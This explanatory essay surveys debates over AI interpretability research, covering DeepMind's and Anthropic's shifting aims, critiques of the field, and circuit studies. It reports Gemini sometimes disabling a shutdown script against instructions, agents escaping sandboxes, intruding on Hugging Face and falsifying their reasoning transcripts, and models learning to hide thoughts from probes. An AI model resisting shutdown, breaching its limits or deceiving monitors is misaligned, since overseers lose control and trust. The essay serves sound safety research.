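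Researchers on the team can also start a project without a task and follow their curiosity, if they start somewhere promising and set a time limit, usually two weeks. In late 2025, for example, they were reading transcripts from the training of Google's Gemini 3, looking for odd behaviour. When the time is up, they look for a task that tests whether what they have learned is true and useful, which can be as simple as predicting what a particular change to the model will do. If they cannot find one, the team recommends at most one extension, also with a time limit.

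The team differs from Gao in where it starts. The team does not consider toy models or tiny language models, such as the smallest GPT-2, promising by default, because their quirks may not carry over to the most capable systems. By that standard, the complete account of GPT-1 that Gao hopes for would need an unusually convincing link to a safety goal.

On every project, the team first tries simple methods such as prompting, probes, steering and reading the model's reasoning. Another is the prefill attack, in which a researcher writes the opening of the model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and lets the model continue. The team turns to more elaborate methods only when the simple ones fail. It would welcome a highly complex method, even one that came from full reverse-engineering, if it demonstrably did better on a task that mattered.

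This makes the team's subject much broader. The team used to study models' internals only to understand the models. Now it will also study internals for other purposes and try to understand models by other means.

| | Aims to understand the model | Has another aim, such as control |
|---|---|---|
| **Uses internals** | Circuit analysis | Steering a model so that it does not notice a test; probes that detect misuse |
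| **Does not use internals** | Reading the model's reasoning; prefill attacks | Most ordinary machine learning |

The team's members say that this is no longer mechanistic interpretability, and that they do not much care what anyone calls it.

### The model that disabled its shutdown script

The team's main example of trying simple methods first did not involve examining the model's internals. A model works through a series of maths problems in a computer terminal, using a command to fetch each new one. Before it finishes, it learns that fetching the next problem will lead to a shutdown. It has access to the shutdown script and can disable it. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes did so, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown.

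This looks like self-preservation, which safety researchers have long feared. Nanda told Wiblin that he took on the project because he thought the danger might be real, while his manager expected it to be boring. Methods that examine a model's internals took a lot of compute to run on such a large model, so Senthooran Rajamanoharan, who co-wrote the post, began by reading its reasoning. The model wrote that it had ten problems to do and could not do them after a shutdown. Sometimes it wrote that such easy problems might be a pretext and that the shutdown script might be the real puzzle. Nanda compares the first line of reasoning to that of a coding agent that postpones a laptop's update for half an hour because its work is almost done.

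Rajamanoharan drew hypotheses from the model's written reasoning. One was that the model put the problems first because nobody had made clear which instruction mattered more. To test this, he told the model in the prompt that allowing the shutdown was more important than finishing the problems, and it always complied. It also stopped resisting when he promised in the prompt that another model would finish the task.

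In one version of the prompt, the team told Gemini that after it finished its task, they would wipe the machine, delete the model and replace it with a better one, and they asked it to let this happen. Gemini left the script alone. A model trying to survive would have had more reason to interfere than when it faced only a shutdown, while a model trying only to finish its problems would have had no reason to, because the deletion came afterwards.

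The finding is convincing for this model in this setting. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even after the clarification. Nanda's team could not investigate because those models are closed, but it guessed that models trained for coding may be drawn to anything that looks like a coding puzzle. Rewording a prompt also would not expose a model that complied only because it recognised the test.

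The method worked well partly because Gemini wrote down its reasons, which models do not always do. Nanda helped with a study in which models gave inconsistent answers when researchers swapped the order of two chemical elements in a question. Each time, the models gave a made-up argument that never mentioned the order. He still thinks reading a model's reasoning can catch serious sabotage, since anything complicated may be hard for a model to plan without writing some of it down.

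Investigations become much harder when models tamper with the evidence, as a case from July 2026 shows. AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that the outside investigators relied on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and on a message board the agents had used. The agents had researched ways to falsify their transcripts, and METR, one of the investigators, found small falsifications in roughly 7 per cent of those it evaluated. As far as the reports show, nobody examined the model's activations.

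Henry takes this as an argument for looking inside models. But he also cites OpenAI's estimate that its monitor for written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in if it had been running. It is unclear whether internal methods would have helped much. Henry quotes the DeepMind team's admission that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models, complex environments and long chains of thought.

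### Anthropic's change of priorities

Lindsey's team at Anthropic has turned from full decomposition towards work that should affect safety now or within 6 to 18 months. Some of this work is forensic: after a model has attacked outside systems or tried to cover up a forbidden action, investigators want to know what in its situation led it to act, and the company needs an explanation the public can follow. Nanda had described the same need in a talk a year earlier. He said that a model that put a serious security hole into the code that monitors it might be malicious or merely confused, and that nobody would respond properly without a rigorous case for what had happened. The shutdown study was small-scale practice for this kind of investigation.

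Lindsey's team also wants to catch misbehaviour during training and use, and to predict how training will affect the goals of later models. Such predictions require basic science, and the team still does some. It studies how models think, now at several levels of abstraction, and how they apply what they learned in training to new situations.

The team is still building tools too, including one that a team with more ambitious goals could also have built. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improvement to the Jacobian lens, a method for reading out the concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. The original lens averages these tables over many positions in text, and some positions contribute mostly noise. The new version sorts activations into clusters,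 fits a table to each cluster and learns how much weight to give each table, which in practice mostly means discarding the bad ones. In the researchers' tests, it more reliably revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

The change at Anthropic therefore looks like less of a reversal than DeepMind's. Anthropic presents it as an evolution from mapping models' mechanisms to applying its methods to real models. Lindsey's reasons concern what safety work needs now, and they would apply even if full understanding were possible in the long run. Nanda's team at DeepMind changed how it judges research because it argued that its old goal was out of reach and that researchers had been fooling themselves about progress.

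The two teams also put different weight on black-box methods. Reading a model's reasoning worked better than Nanda's team had expected, although Nanda called the opportunity "very fragile". Lindsey's team expects reading the reasoning to become less reliable and wants monitors that read activations directly. This difference may be due less to philosophy than to changes in the models during the year between the two announcements.

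Before either announcement, Lindsey was leading work that Nanda's team at DeepMind admired. The team describes his group, then five people, as choosing an interesting question, such as what the "Assistant" persona of a chatbot is. The group then tries probes, steering and anything else that seems promising until it works out what is going on. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not particularly helpful along the way, and he is wary of focusing on them too much. Nanda's team considers the group unusually successful and thinks the group's strengths justify looser limits on curiosity, but it doubts that many of its own readers have the same strengths.

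### Whether task scores crowd out understanding

Lindsey's wariness resembles the complaint in *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, which describes two scoreboards, one for what researchers have learned about a model and one for how far they have improved a chosen result, for example by reducing deception. A method can do well on one without doing well on the other. The author expects a field that keeps both to end up looking only at results, because a rising number is easier to recognise as progress. Researchers who study internals are then at a disadvantage, because they have to do extra work that their competitors don't.

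The DeepMind team had already answered part of this. It requires people who propose a new method to compare it with simpler ones, but people who explain a behaviour that matters for safety need only make correct predictions that are not obvious. The team also points, as a direct test of understanding, to an exercise in which researchers gave a model a hidden goal and others tried to discover it.

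This reply works only to the extent that the tasks require understanding. Someone can correctly predict that subtracting a direction will change a model's behaviour without knowing why. The DeepMind team itself notes that investigators in the hidden-goal exercise had access to training documents, some of them obviously suspicious, so some of the successful solutions were essentially sophisticated text searches.

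The critic's main example is the natural language autoencoder, introduced at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). The method trains two copies of the model under study, one to describe an activation in words and the other to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so the description must carry information about the activation, but nothing directly rewards it for being true. The developers acknowledge that the describing copy might infer things that the activation does not contain, and that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given description. The critic concludes that the method does not provide understanding and might also fail as a safety monitor by reporting thoughts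 the model never had.

So far the method has done better in practice than this suggests. AI agents equipped with it outperformed the baselines on a test that required a full investigation of a deliberately misaligned model. Anthropic also used it to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and checked the findings with independent methods. A tool whose output is sometimes made up can still provide good leads if people check them. But the critic is right that a description of an activation does not explain how the network computed anything, even if the description is useful in an audit.

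The critic wants researchers to choose between understanding the model and improving results, and to be honest about which they have chosen. Nanda's team has largely done this, since it says openly that its work is no longer mechanistic interpretability and drops internal methods when simpler ones work better. The critic's warning applies better to researchers who report only task scores but still describe their work as understanding the model.

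### Ngo's complaint about the field

Richard Ngo, a safety researcher formerly at OpenAI, doubted that good science can start from a plan for having an impact. In a comment under the DeepMind post, he argued that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that nobody could have identified their uses beforehand. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin, before developing their theories, trying to predict how those theories would change the world and considering only plans that would work within ten years.

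The post had already conceded that undirected research might produce the most important insights. The reply was that it is hard to know which ideas deserve persistence, since a researcher who pursues a hard problem for months may lose those months. The examples of Newton and Darwin show that great discoveries can come without a plan for impact, but not how often unplanned research leads to one, because few people remember the researchers who found nothing. And if AGI is only a few years away, a theory that takes twenty years to mature will come too late to make it safe.

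Another commenter pointed out that curiosity also drove much of the progress in AI, and so helped create the danger. Ngo answered that early AI researchers had tried to understand cognition, but that the field put this aside during the rise of deep learning to pursue scores that were easier to measure. If so, the pattern that the essay on the two scoreboards describes has already occurred once, on a much larger scale. Ngo admitted that such a story is easy to fit to the past.

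He complained more broadly that a generation of safety researchers had become "marginalist", looking for feasible steps that each reduce the risk somewhat. He wrote that large parts of the field do not even aspire to solve misalignment, the problem of AI systems with the wrong goals. He later clarified that he mainly meant other work, which he considered less relevant than Nanda's, but he still felt that pragmatic interpretability was a step in the same direction. In his view, older researchers, including those at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had at least known what it would feel like to make progress towards understanding intelligence. He feared that their successors would give up on that ideal without ever learning what it was.

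Rohin Shah replied that some people believe marginalist work can substantially reduce the risk, and that not everyone agrees people must understand intelligence from first principles or die. He added that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from such work, so anyone who thinks it can succeed should generally prefer it. Nanda agreed. He does not expect anything to "solve" alignment, but he thinks marginalist approaches can greatly reduce the risk. He wrote that a radically new approach might achieve even more, or might waste a great deal of time.

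Shah's point about progress is strongest in fields where people can recover from their mistakes. Aircraft became safe through a long series of small improvements, and engineers made many of them after crashes. With AI, the argument depends on whether developers could correct a serious failure after it happened.

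## The case that interpretability misses the central problem

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) doubts that developers will get to learn from their mistakes, because he expects the first serious mistake with a sufficiently capable AI to kill everyone. *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists his reasons for expecting this, several of which concern interpretability.

Yudkowsky asks what would happen if developers could read a model well enough to see that it was planning to kill people, while it was still too weak to succeed. A careful company might refuse to run it, but a competitor could build a similar model two years later. Nobody would have learned from the discovery how to build a stronger model without such plans.

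Other critics argue that safety researchers have better methods than interpretability, or that networks are too complex to reverse-engineer. Someone could accept any one of these arguments and reject the others.

### Finding a bad goal does not supply a good one

Training scores what a model does, and different goals can lead to the same behaviour. Yudkowsky compares this with evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants but produced people who want other things and invented contraception. He writes that nobody has a general way to put a particular goal into a model, or to verify that it is there.

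Interpretability might supply the verification, but not a way to put the goal in.

Finding the cause of a problem is sometimes enough to fix it. In a 2018 experiment, David Bau and colleagues studied a network that generated pictures of churches, often with trees. They marked the trees, found the units most responsible for those parts of the pictures and switched them off, and the trees disappeared. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie points out in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) that this method starts from a visible difference in the output. A deceptive model's answers look like an honest model's, so researchers would have nothing to mark.

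If developers can't repair a model, they can train another one. Nanda (2022) lists 19 arguments for how interpretability might reduce the risk from AI in *A longlist of theories of impact for interpretability*, which he compiled in one to three hours while at Anthropic. In one, developers check a finished model and release it only if they are confident that it is safe. Nanda calls this a mulligan, after the free second shot in golf. In another, they check during training and abandon a bad run before it has cost much.

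How much a second training attempt helps depends on why the first one failed. Suppose a detector flags 90 per cent of unsafe models and no safe ones. If each attempt has an independent 30 per cent chance of producing a safe model, developers who keep trying until a model passes will end up with a safe one 81 per cent of the time. But if a flaw in the training method makes every model unsafe, each model has a 10 per cent chance of passing, and there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one will pass within five attempts.

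Charlie Steiner, whom Segerie quotes, thinks AI projects are closer to the second case. Developers who get a bad result will get another one unless they understand what went wrong.

Rohin Shah raised a related doubt in a comment under Nanda's list. If an audit finds a model safe, he argued, the model would have been safe without the audit. If it finds a danger, the developers hold the model back and somebody else releases a dangerous one. This made Shah more interested in using interpretability during training, though he did not think researchers had to choose between the two uses.

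Shah's doubt and Yudkowsky's story about the competitor both rest on the assumption that the discovery would not change anyone else's plans. But Nanda's list includes the hope that a clear example of a model that only seemed trustworthy would persuade other developers to slow down. Whether it would depends on companies and governments, and better tools would affect their decisions only by making the evidence harder to dismiss.

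### Training against the detector

Instead of discarding a bad model, developers could use the detector to shape it. Nanda's list includes putting an interpretability tool into the loss function, the quantity that training makes as small as possible. With a linear probe for some bad thought, the loss might be:

L = L_task + β (w · a)

Here L_task measures how badly the model does its job, a is the list of activations, w holds the probe's weights, and β sets how heavily training penalises a high score on the probe.

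Yudkowsky writes, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." He argues that training a model against the bad thoughts we detect rewards it both for having fewer bad thoughts and for having ones that are harder to detect.

This could happen in the imaginary three-neuron model. Its cat probe has weights (0.8, 0, 0.35), and the cat direction scores 0.76. If training moves the concept to (0, 0.9, 0), the score falls to zero. Later layers can learn to read "cat" from the new direction, and the penalty does not discourage the model from using directions that the probe ignores.

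Nanda allows for this in his list. In the ambitious version of the idea, the tool is so good that training cannot produce a model that evades it. In the modest version, evasion is possible but difficult, so training tends to produce honest thinking.

The dispute is therefore partly about which change is easier to make. A model is more likely to hide thoughts that help it earn reward, as Astral Codex Ten pointed out, so the penalty is least reliable in the cases where developers most need it.

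A Google DeepMind researcher who replied to Segerie pointed out that the objection applies to any technique for building aligned models. For example, a model that learns from people's ratings may learn in part to fool the raters. This is fair, but developers who train on ratings can still use a probe as an independent check. If they train on the probe itself, it is no longer independent, and they need another check.

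Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried using interpretability in training without making it part of the loss. In a 2022 project that Segerie describes, its researchers built a classifier to recognise text in which someone gets hurt. People tried to write passages it would misclassify, using a tool that highlighted the words that most affected its output. The researchers then trained the classifier on the passages it had misclassified.

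On text like its training data, the classifier missed 2.5 per cent of injuries at the start and 0.003 per cent by the end. But people using the tool could still find a new passage that fooled it in 26 minutes, up from 13. The project did not test Yudkowsky's claim about thoughts, because a small classifier has no plans to hide. It did show that developers can fix nearly every failure they see on ordinary text and still leave many that someone searching for them can find.

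### Retargeting the search

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, is friendlier to the field. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits* (2022), he writes that he "full-throatedly" endorses more effort on interpretability. But he worries about what he calls the sharp left turn, a point at which an AI's abilities start to work far outside the situations it trained on, while its good behaviour does not carry over.

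Soares thinks interpretability would solve this problem only if it succeeded wildly. The tools would have to keep working on difficult concepts after the turn. The AI's design would have to let people aim it at a goal of their choice, and the tools would have to give them a deep enough understanding to do so. Soares is sceptical of all three, and expects interpretability to strengthen some other plan that nobody has yet.

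But he would count an attempt to meet these conditions as "a real effort by humanity to solve its central technical challenge". Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the post, calls interpretability the field's big bottleneck in a reply that Soares says he likes. Soares objects to researchers aiming at easier targets, so his criticism applies more to Nanda's current approach than to Olah's or Gao's.

John Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) proposes a way to aim an AI at a chosen goal, which he calls retargeting the search. A satellite navigation system uses the same procedure to find a route to any address, so changing the destination only requires changing the address. Wentworth suggests that a capable AI may contain a similar procedure for finding the plan that best achieves its goal. Developers would leave that procedure alone and replace the goal with one of their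 own.

They would first find the AI's internal concept for what they want it to pursue. Then they would find the search procedure and rewire it so that it uses this concept as its goal. The plan needs two assumptions:

- The AI has learned a concept close enough to a suitable goal, such as "what the user intends". Wentworth bases this on the natural abstraction hypothesis, roughly that the structure of the world leads different minds to similar concepts.
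- The AI has developed a general-purpose search that accepts different goals.

If both hold, retargeting removes the inner alignment problem, which is the problem of making an AI pursue the goal its training was meant to instil. Developers would set the goal directly instead of relying on training to produce it. Yudkowsky says detection leaves out this step.

Developers would still have to choose the right goal, and Wentworth does not consider the method robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong goal could be fatal. He also expects that developers would have to build the goal from the AI's own concepts, since the AI may not have a ready-made one, and reset it repeatedly during training. He offers the method as a baseline that shows which problems remain.

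Commenters on Wentworth's post argued mostly about the second assumption. Shah thinks the systems that matter probably won't contain a search that developers can retarget. A model that can do 10¹⁵ operations cannot compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, in which case most of its intelligence lies in how it generates those plans. If its way of generating plans developed around the old goal, a model given a new goal would only be choosing among plans made for the old one.

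Another commenter cited the chess program Stockfish. It searches through possible moves, so in principle someone could set it to keep as many pawns as possible instead of winning. But the program is fast because it has specialised ways of judging whether a move helps it win, and its table of solved endgames would be useless for the new goal.

Wentworth replied that good shortcuts often depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, for example, a searcher can estimate distances in a straight line, ignoring the walls, whatever the destination. He also argued that people can turn the same mind to very different jobs, such as finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice or writing April Fools' jokes. He admitted that most people rarely use this ability and mostly act on habit. Shah came to accept that an AI could have the structure Wentworth described, but still expected real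 systems to rely mainly on specialised habits.

Shah also objected that retargeting needs the exact location of the goal and the search, so tools that find them only roughly are no help. This would matter even if Wentworth were right about search. Some other safety methods can use weak interpretability. In debate, for instance, two AIs argue in front of a judge, and one could point out that the other is thinking about making pathogens. The judge does not need a full account of either network. Because retargeting needs more precision, its odds of success are similar to those of the ambitious bet, although it would not require researchers to explain the whole network.

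Researchers have tried parts of this on small systems. Some have found signs that a chess-playing network looks ahead at future positions, which is a narrow kind of search. Others have worked on controlling a network that solves mazes. Segerie considers their technique promising because developers might need to understand only the part of a model that handles its motivation. But a maze-solver's goals can be as simple as a location, so success with one would not show that a language model stores "what the user intends" in a form that developers can swap in.

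Segerie doubts that steering, which looks like a simpler version of retargeting, adds much to prompting. He imagines recording a deceptive model's activations on a joyful prompt and a sad one, then steering the model with the difference. He suggests that the model might become joyful but remain deceptive.

### Whether other methods do each job better

Segerie's main argument is that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better with other methods. He concluded this after going through Nanda's list, which by then had 20 items.

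| Use on Nanda's list | What Segerie would do instead |
|---|---|
| Predict what future systems will do | Measure behaviour during training and read the latest research |
| Catch deception | Read written reasoning, check answers for consistency, build small deceptive models to study |
| Train models to act for the right reasons | Reward each step of their written reasoning |
| Help developers trust one another | Work on regulation and persuade experts |
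| Learn new facts from what a model knows | Watch what it does, as Go players learn from Go programs |

Some of these comparisons are convincing. Nanda cited induction heads as a sign that interpretability could help predict sudden gains in ability. Segerie answers that researchers could already see the jump in ability by measuring the model's errors and asking it to copy random sequences. By looking inside the model, they learned that the jump coincided with the appearance of induction heads.

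Segerie also argues that some causes of behaviour lie outside the network. If an AI looks up a recipe and follows it, studying its internals will show that it follows recipes, but the danger may be in the recipe. People can also understand something completely and still be in danger from it, as with nuclear weapons.

Segerie's preferred way to catch deception, reading the reasoning that models write out, has held up less well. He thought it about 60 per cent likely that the first human-level AI would have to write out much of its reasoning to plan a catastrophe, and he was confident that models would need written reasoning for the foreseeable future. He therefore called interpretability "not 'urgent'". By December 2026, Lindsey was citing how much new models think without writing it down as a reason to read their activations. This trend counts against Segerie's forecast more than his advice,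 because he had hoped that developers would take steps to keep models' reasoning readable.

Segerie cites *AGI Ruin* in support, but the two critiques disagree about whether behaviour can reveal deception. Yudkowsky says that people cannot learn from an AI's behaviour what it wants to hide, while most of Segerie's methods for catching deception rely on behaviour or written reasoning. If Yudkowsky is right, these methods will fail against a capable deceiver too.

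Richard Ngo replied to Segerie that nobody can list a discovery's uses in advance, an argument he later used against Nanda's team. He also said interpretability was clearly the best bet for a principled understanding of deep learning, and argued that safety by design depends on understanding what happens inside networks. But he agreed that too many junior researchers were probably choosing the field.

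Someone answered Ngo that researchers who want such an understanding should pursue it directly, and mentioned existing mathematical theories of deep learning. This is a good reply to the claim that interpretability is the best route, but it doesn't address Ngo's point that people who judge a discovery by its foreseeable uses will underestimate its value.

In *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, Dmitry Vaintrob set out to refute general arguments against the field. One is the argument from cryptography that a network could in principle hide deceptive behaviour so well that no method could find it. Vaintrob accepts this but says it concerns all possible networks, while developers deal only with those that training produces. Similarly, software engineers can prove things about many real programs, although no method works for all programs.

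Vaintrob concludes that some fundamental interpretability research is worthwhile. His argument requires only a plausible future in which interpretability helps, and he does not claim that any of the futures he describes is more than 50 per cent likely. But Segerie had already written that the number of people in the field should probably not be zero. They still disagree about how many people should work on interpretability, and showing that it could plausibly help cannot settle that.

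Segerie also worries that interpretability may speed up the development of dangerous AI. He mentions that understanding induction heads led to better model designs. Christopher Potts, a Stanford researcher who defends the field, cites the same discovery as a success in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). He says it improved state space models, an alternative to the usual design of language models.

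Potts conceded in August 2025 that he still could not point to a safety success story for interpretability. His example is a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users to an extreme degree. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody traced the flattery to a circuit. If his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely on adversarial testing in the near term. He would also invest seriously in interpretability, because he expects behavioural tests to break down as the stakes rise.

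### Complex systems and their parts

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) object to the method itself. They argue that neural networks are complex systems, with huge numbers of parts and weak connections. Scientists do not usually explain such systems from the bottom up, they argue, and meteorologists, for example, do not forecast the weather by tracking individual molecules.

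Hendrycks and Hiscott's main argument is that any explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind must leave out some of what an advanced model does. The model's weights fill terabytes, while such an explanation might be a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, developers could probably have built a much smaller model. They think the explanation will leave out the rare cases that fit no simple rule, which are often where the risks are.

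Critics also point to results that looked good at first but failed later tests. One popular method coloured the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. In 2020, researchers found that some of these pictures barely changed when they replaced layers of the trained network with random numbers, so the pictures could not have shown what the network had learned. Other researchers thought they had found what a neuron in the language model BERT responded to, but the pattern vanished when they tried different text.

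Google DeepMind spent months in 2023 tracing how its 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla did one task. When its researchers slightly changed the question format, the components they had found worked less well. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent". Potts's examples show that this is too strong for AI research in general, though his own admission supports it for safety as of 2025.

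The argument about length is weaker than it seems, because nobody needs to hold the whole explanation in mind. A commenter on Segerie's post estimated that a good explanation of a trillion-parameter model would run to at least 200,000 pages. People could look things up in it, as in a library, though Shah's objection to relying on lookups would still apply.

Vaintrob draws a more hopeful conclusion from a comparison similar to the weather one. Engineers can work out whether a bridge will stand without tracking the vibration of its crystals, because the small-scale details affect the large scale only through a few quantities, such as heat and strain. If networks have the same property, researchers could check for deception, which is a large-scale behaviour, without a complete account of the neurons. Vaintrob admits it may be hard to prove that a network has this property. Without a proof, researchers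 could not rule out a rare case in which a small-scale detail changes the network's large-scale behaviour.

Potts, like Ho at Goodfire, thinks networks should be easier to study than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. This does not answer the version of the complexity argument in *The Limited Upside of Interpretability*, which is that an AI agent acts in a world that is not closed, and running the agent may be the quickest way to find out what it will do there. Simplified models might still make reliable predictions, but only about narrow questions. A narrow prediction can be enough for safety if it covers the behavior that matters. Developers do not need to foresee every sentence an agent writes to predict that it will not disable its monitoring.

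Hendrycks and Hiscott still want researchers to look inside models. They recommend representation engineering, which works with patterns of activity across many neurons and includes methods such as steering. Hendrycks reports that he and his colleagues have used it to make models more honest, remove dangerous knowledge and edit models' values. In practice, the two critics are closer to Nanda's team than to Yudkowsky.

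It also leaves them open to Yudkowsky's objection. They propose to write safety goals in terms of a model's representations and then engineer the model until it meets them. If developers do this by training, the model can meet the goals either because its values have improved or because it now represents its old values differently. This is true whether developers measure one neuron or a pattern across millions.

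## Can a large network be fully understood?

Nobody has yet fully explained a large language model. Researchers have explained particular behaviours in several models, but even those explanations are incomplete. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued that a full explanation is much closer than most of the field believes.

### Mary, John and the backup heads

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Kevin Wang and colleagues traced one behaviour of GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model with 144 attention heads. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". "Mary" is the indirect object, so the researchers named the task indirect object identification.

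"Interpretability in the Wild" describes a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The circuit works by elimination. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice. Others carry this information to the end of the sentence and reduce later heads' attention to "John". Three "name mover" heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it into the answer.

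To test this account, the researchers replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences about other people. The model kept 87 per cent of its preference for "Mary" over "John". The account covers only sentences built from a few templates. It explains why the model prefers one name to the other, but not why the model predicts a name at all. It also leaves out the layers of neurons between the attention layers, which the researchers kept running as normal.

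When the researchers switched off all three name movers, the preference for "Mary" fell by only about 5 per cent, because heads that had done little before began copying the name instead. This effect is called self-repair. Eight of the circuit's 26 heads are backups of this kind.

Shah raised this difficulty about experiments that switch a component off. A small effect could mean that the head does little, or that it does a lot but has good backups. To tell which, researchers have to check how every later component responds to the removal, and a backup may have backups of its own. Testing every combination of the 26 heads would take 2²⁶ experiments, or about 67 million, for one behaviour of a small model.

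In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), Tom McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a larger model. When they disabled one layer, later layers made up for part of the loss, even though the model had never been trained with parts switched off. Some self-repair may be simple arithmetic, because language models rescale their activations to a standard size before making a prediction. If removing a head shrinks the total from 10 to 8, rescaling multiplies every other contribution by 1.25, even though the other components work as before. Yavuz concludes from such findings, in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), that removing a component can understate or overstate its role.

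### Tracing one prompt at a time

In March 2025, Anthropic's researchers published traces of computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model far larger than GPT-2 small. Their method, circuit tracing, first trains a replacement for the model's layers of neurons. Like a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the replacement uses a few features at a time from a large dictionary, but it is trained to reproduce what the layers compute. The researchers can then draw a graph for a single prompt, showing which features activated which others and how strongly.

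For example, when given a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model correctly completes it with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and these combine with features for capital cities to produce the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model works out the state first and has not just memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

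The researchers wrote that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They drew their published examples from these successes, and even a successful graph captures only part of the computation. Where the replacement's output differs from the real layers', they add an error term that nobody has explained. They took a few hours to read the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words.

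The graphs also take the attention heads' behaviour as given. They can show that information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the sentence, but not why a head attended to "Dallas". For the sentence about Mary and John, Wang's team mostly explained where the heads attend.

Explaining a quarter of prompts also does not mean explaining a quarter of the model. A graph for the Dallas prompt does not show whether the model answers the same question about Chicago in the same way. To support a claim about all of a model's behaviour, researchers would need to know which parts of a graph apply to other prompts, and how to recognise the prompts where they do not.

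### Networks built to be easier to read

Leo Gao and his colleagues at OpenAI tried making the network itself simpler. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), they trained small language models with almost all of the weights forced to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron therefore connects to only a few others, so the researchers can follow the connections.

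One of these models has to end a piece of text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies the result to the end of the text. The circuit is small enough to draw in full. Across a set of such tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

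The researchers also used a circuit to predict mistakes. To decide how many brackets to close at the end of a nested list, the model averages a signal over the text so far. They correctly predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. They learned from the circuit why the method works and when it would fail, which Gao considers the purpose of understanding.

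But these models are tiny, and the tasks are simple. For more complicated behaviour, the circuits were larger and the researchers only partly explained them. They estimated that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary model of the same ability. At that rate, a sparse version of a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $10 billion to $100 billion.

Another objection is that a sparse model is a new model, so explaining it does not explain the ones people already use. Gao's team began to address this by training connections that translate between the activations of a sparse model and an ordinary one. If the translation were accurate, researchers could study a behaviour in the sparse model and test their conclusions in the ordinary one. The results were preliminary, and an ordinary model might still have mechanisms with no counterpart in the sparse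 one.

### A different account of the cat-and-car neuron

If Cammarata is right, the neurons of ordinary networks already make sense, so researchers do not need to train a sparse network or a replacement. He bases this view partly on the neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

People had considered whether the neuron detected something cats and cars share. *what are polysemantic neurons*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of sleekness. If the neuron detected sleekness, it should also respond to snakes and ferrets, but according to the explainer, researchers who ran experiments of this kind found that the neuron responded only to cats and cars.

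Cammarata thinks the neuron detects a V shape. According to the Hindustan Times, the neuron also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The earlier experiments may have failed because nobody had thought of the right shared property.

The opposite danger is that an imaginative person can find a phrase to cover almost any list. Hyperdimensional invents a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and insulin, and then observes that Italy produces all of them. A description like this is worth believing only if it predicts new cases. The snail's shell and the dobermann test the V-shape description, which would have been wrong if the neuron had responded to them.

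Cammarata calls the more common pattern recursive generalization. A neuron learns to detect one thing, then something related to it, then something related to that. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it detected two unrelated things. Another neuron fired on words beginning with "pr", but also on strings of apparently random characters and on some Bengali. When Cammarata decoded the strings and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words there too.

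Under superposition, a network with too few neurons should pack more unrelated things into each one, whereas under recursive generalization it should learn broader concepts. Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that the smaller ones learned broader concepts. For example, a small network might have one neuron for cars, while a large one has separate neurons for many kinds of car.

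His most striking result concerns the last layer of InceptionV1, where he and his colleagues had originally found almost no neurons they could interpret. He retrained the model with later design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. If the original neurons had been hard to interpret because the network lacked space for its concepts, retraining it at the same size should not have helped. This is strong evidence that lack of space was not the cause in InceptionV1, assuming that others judge the neurons as he does, but it is weaker evidence about language models, which have far more concepts to represent.

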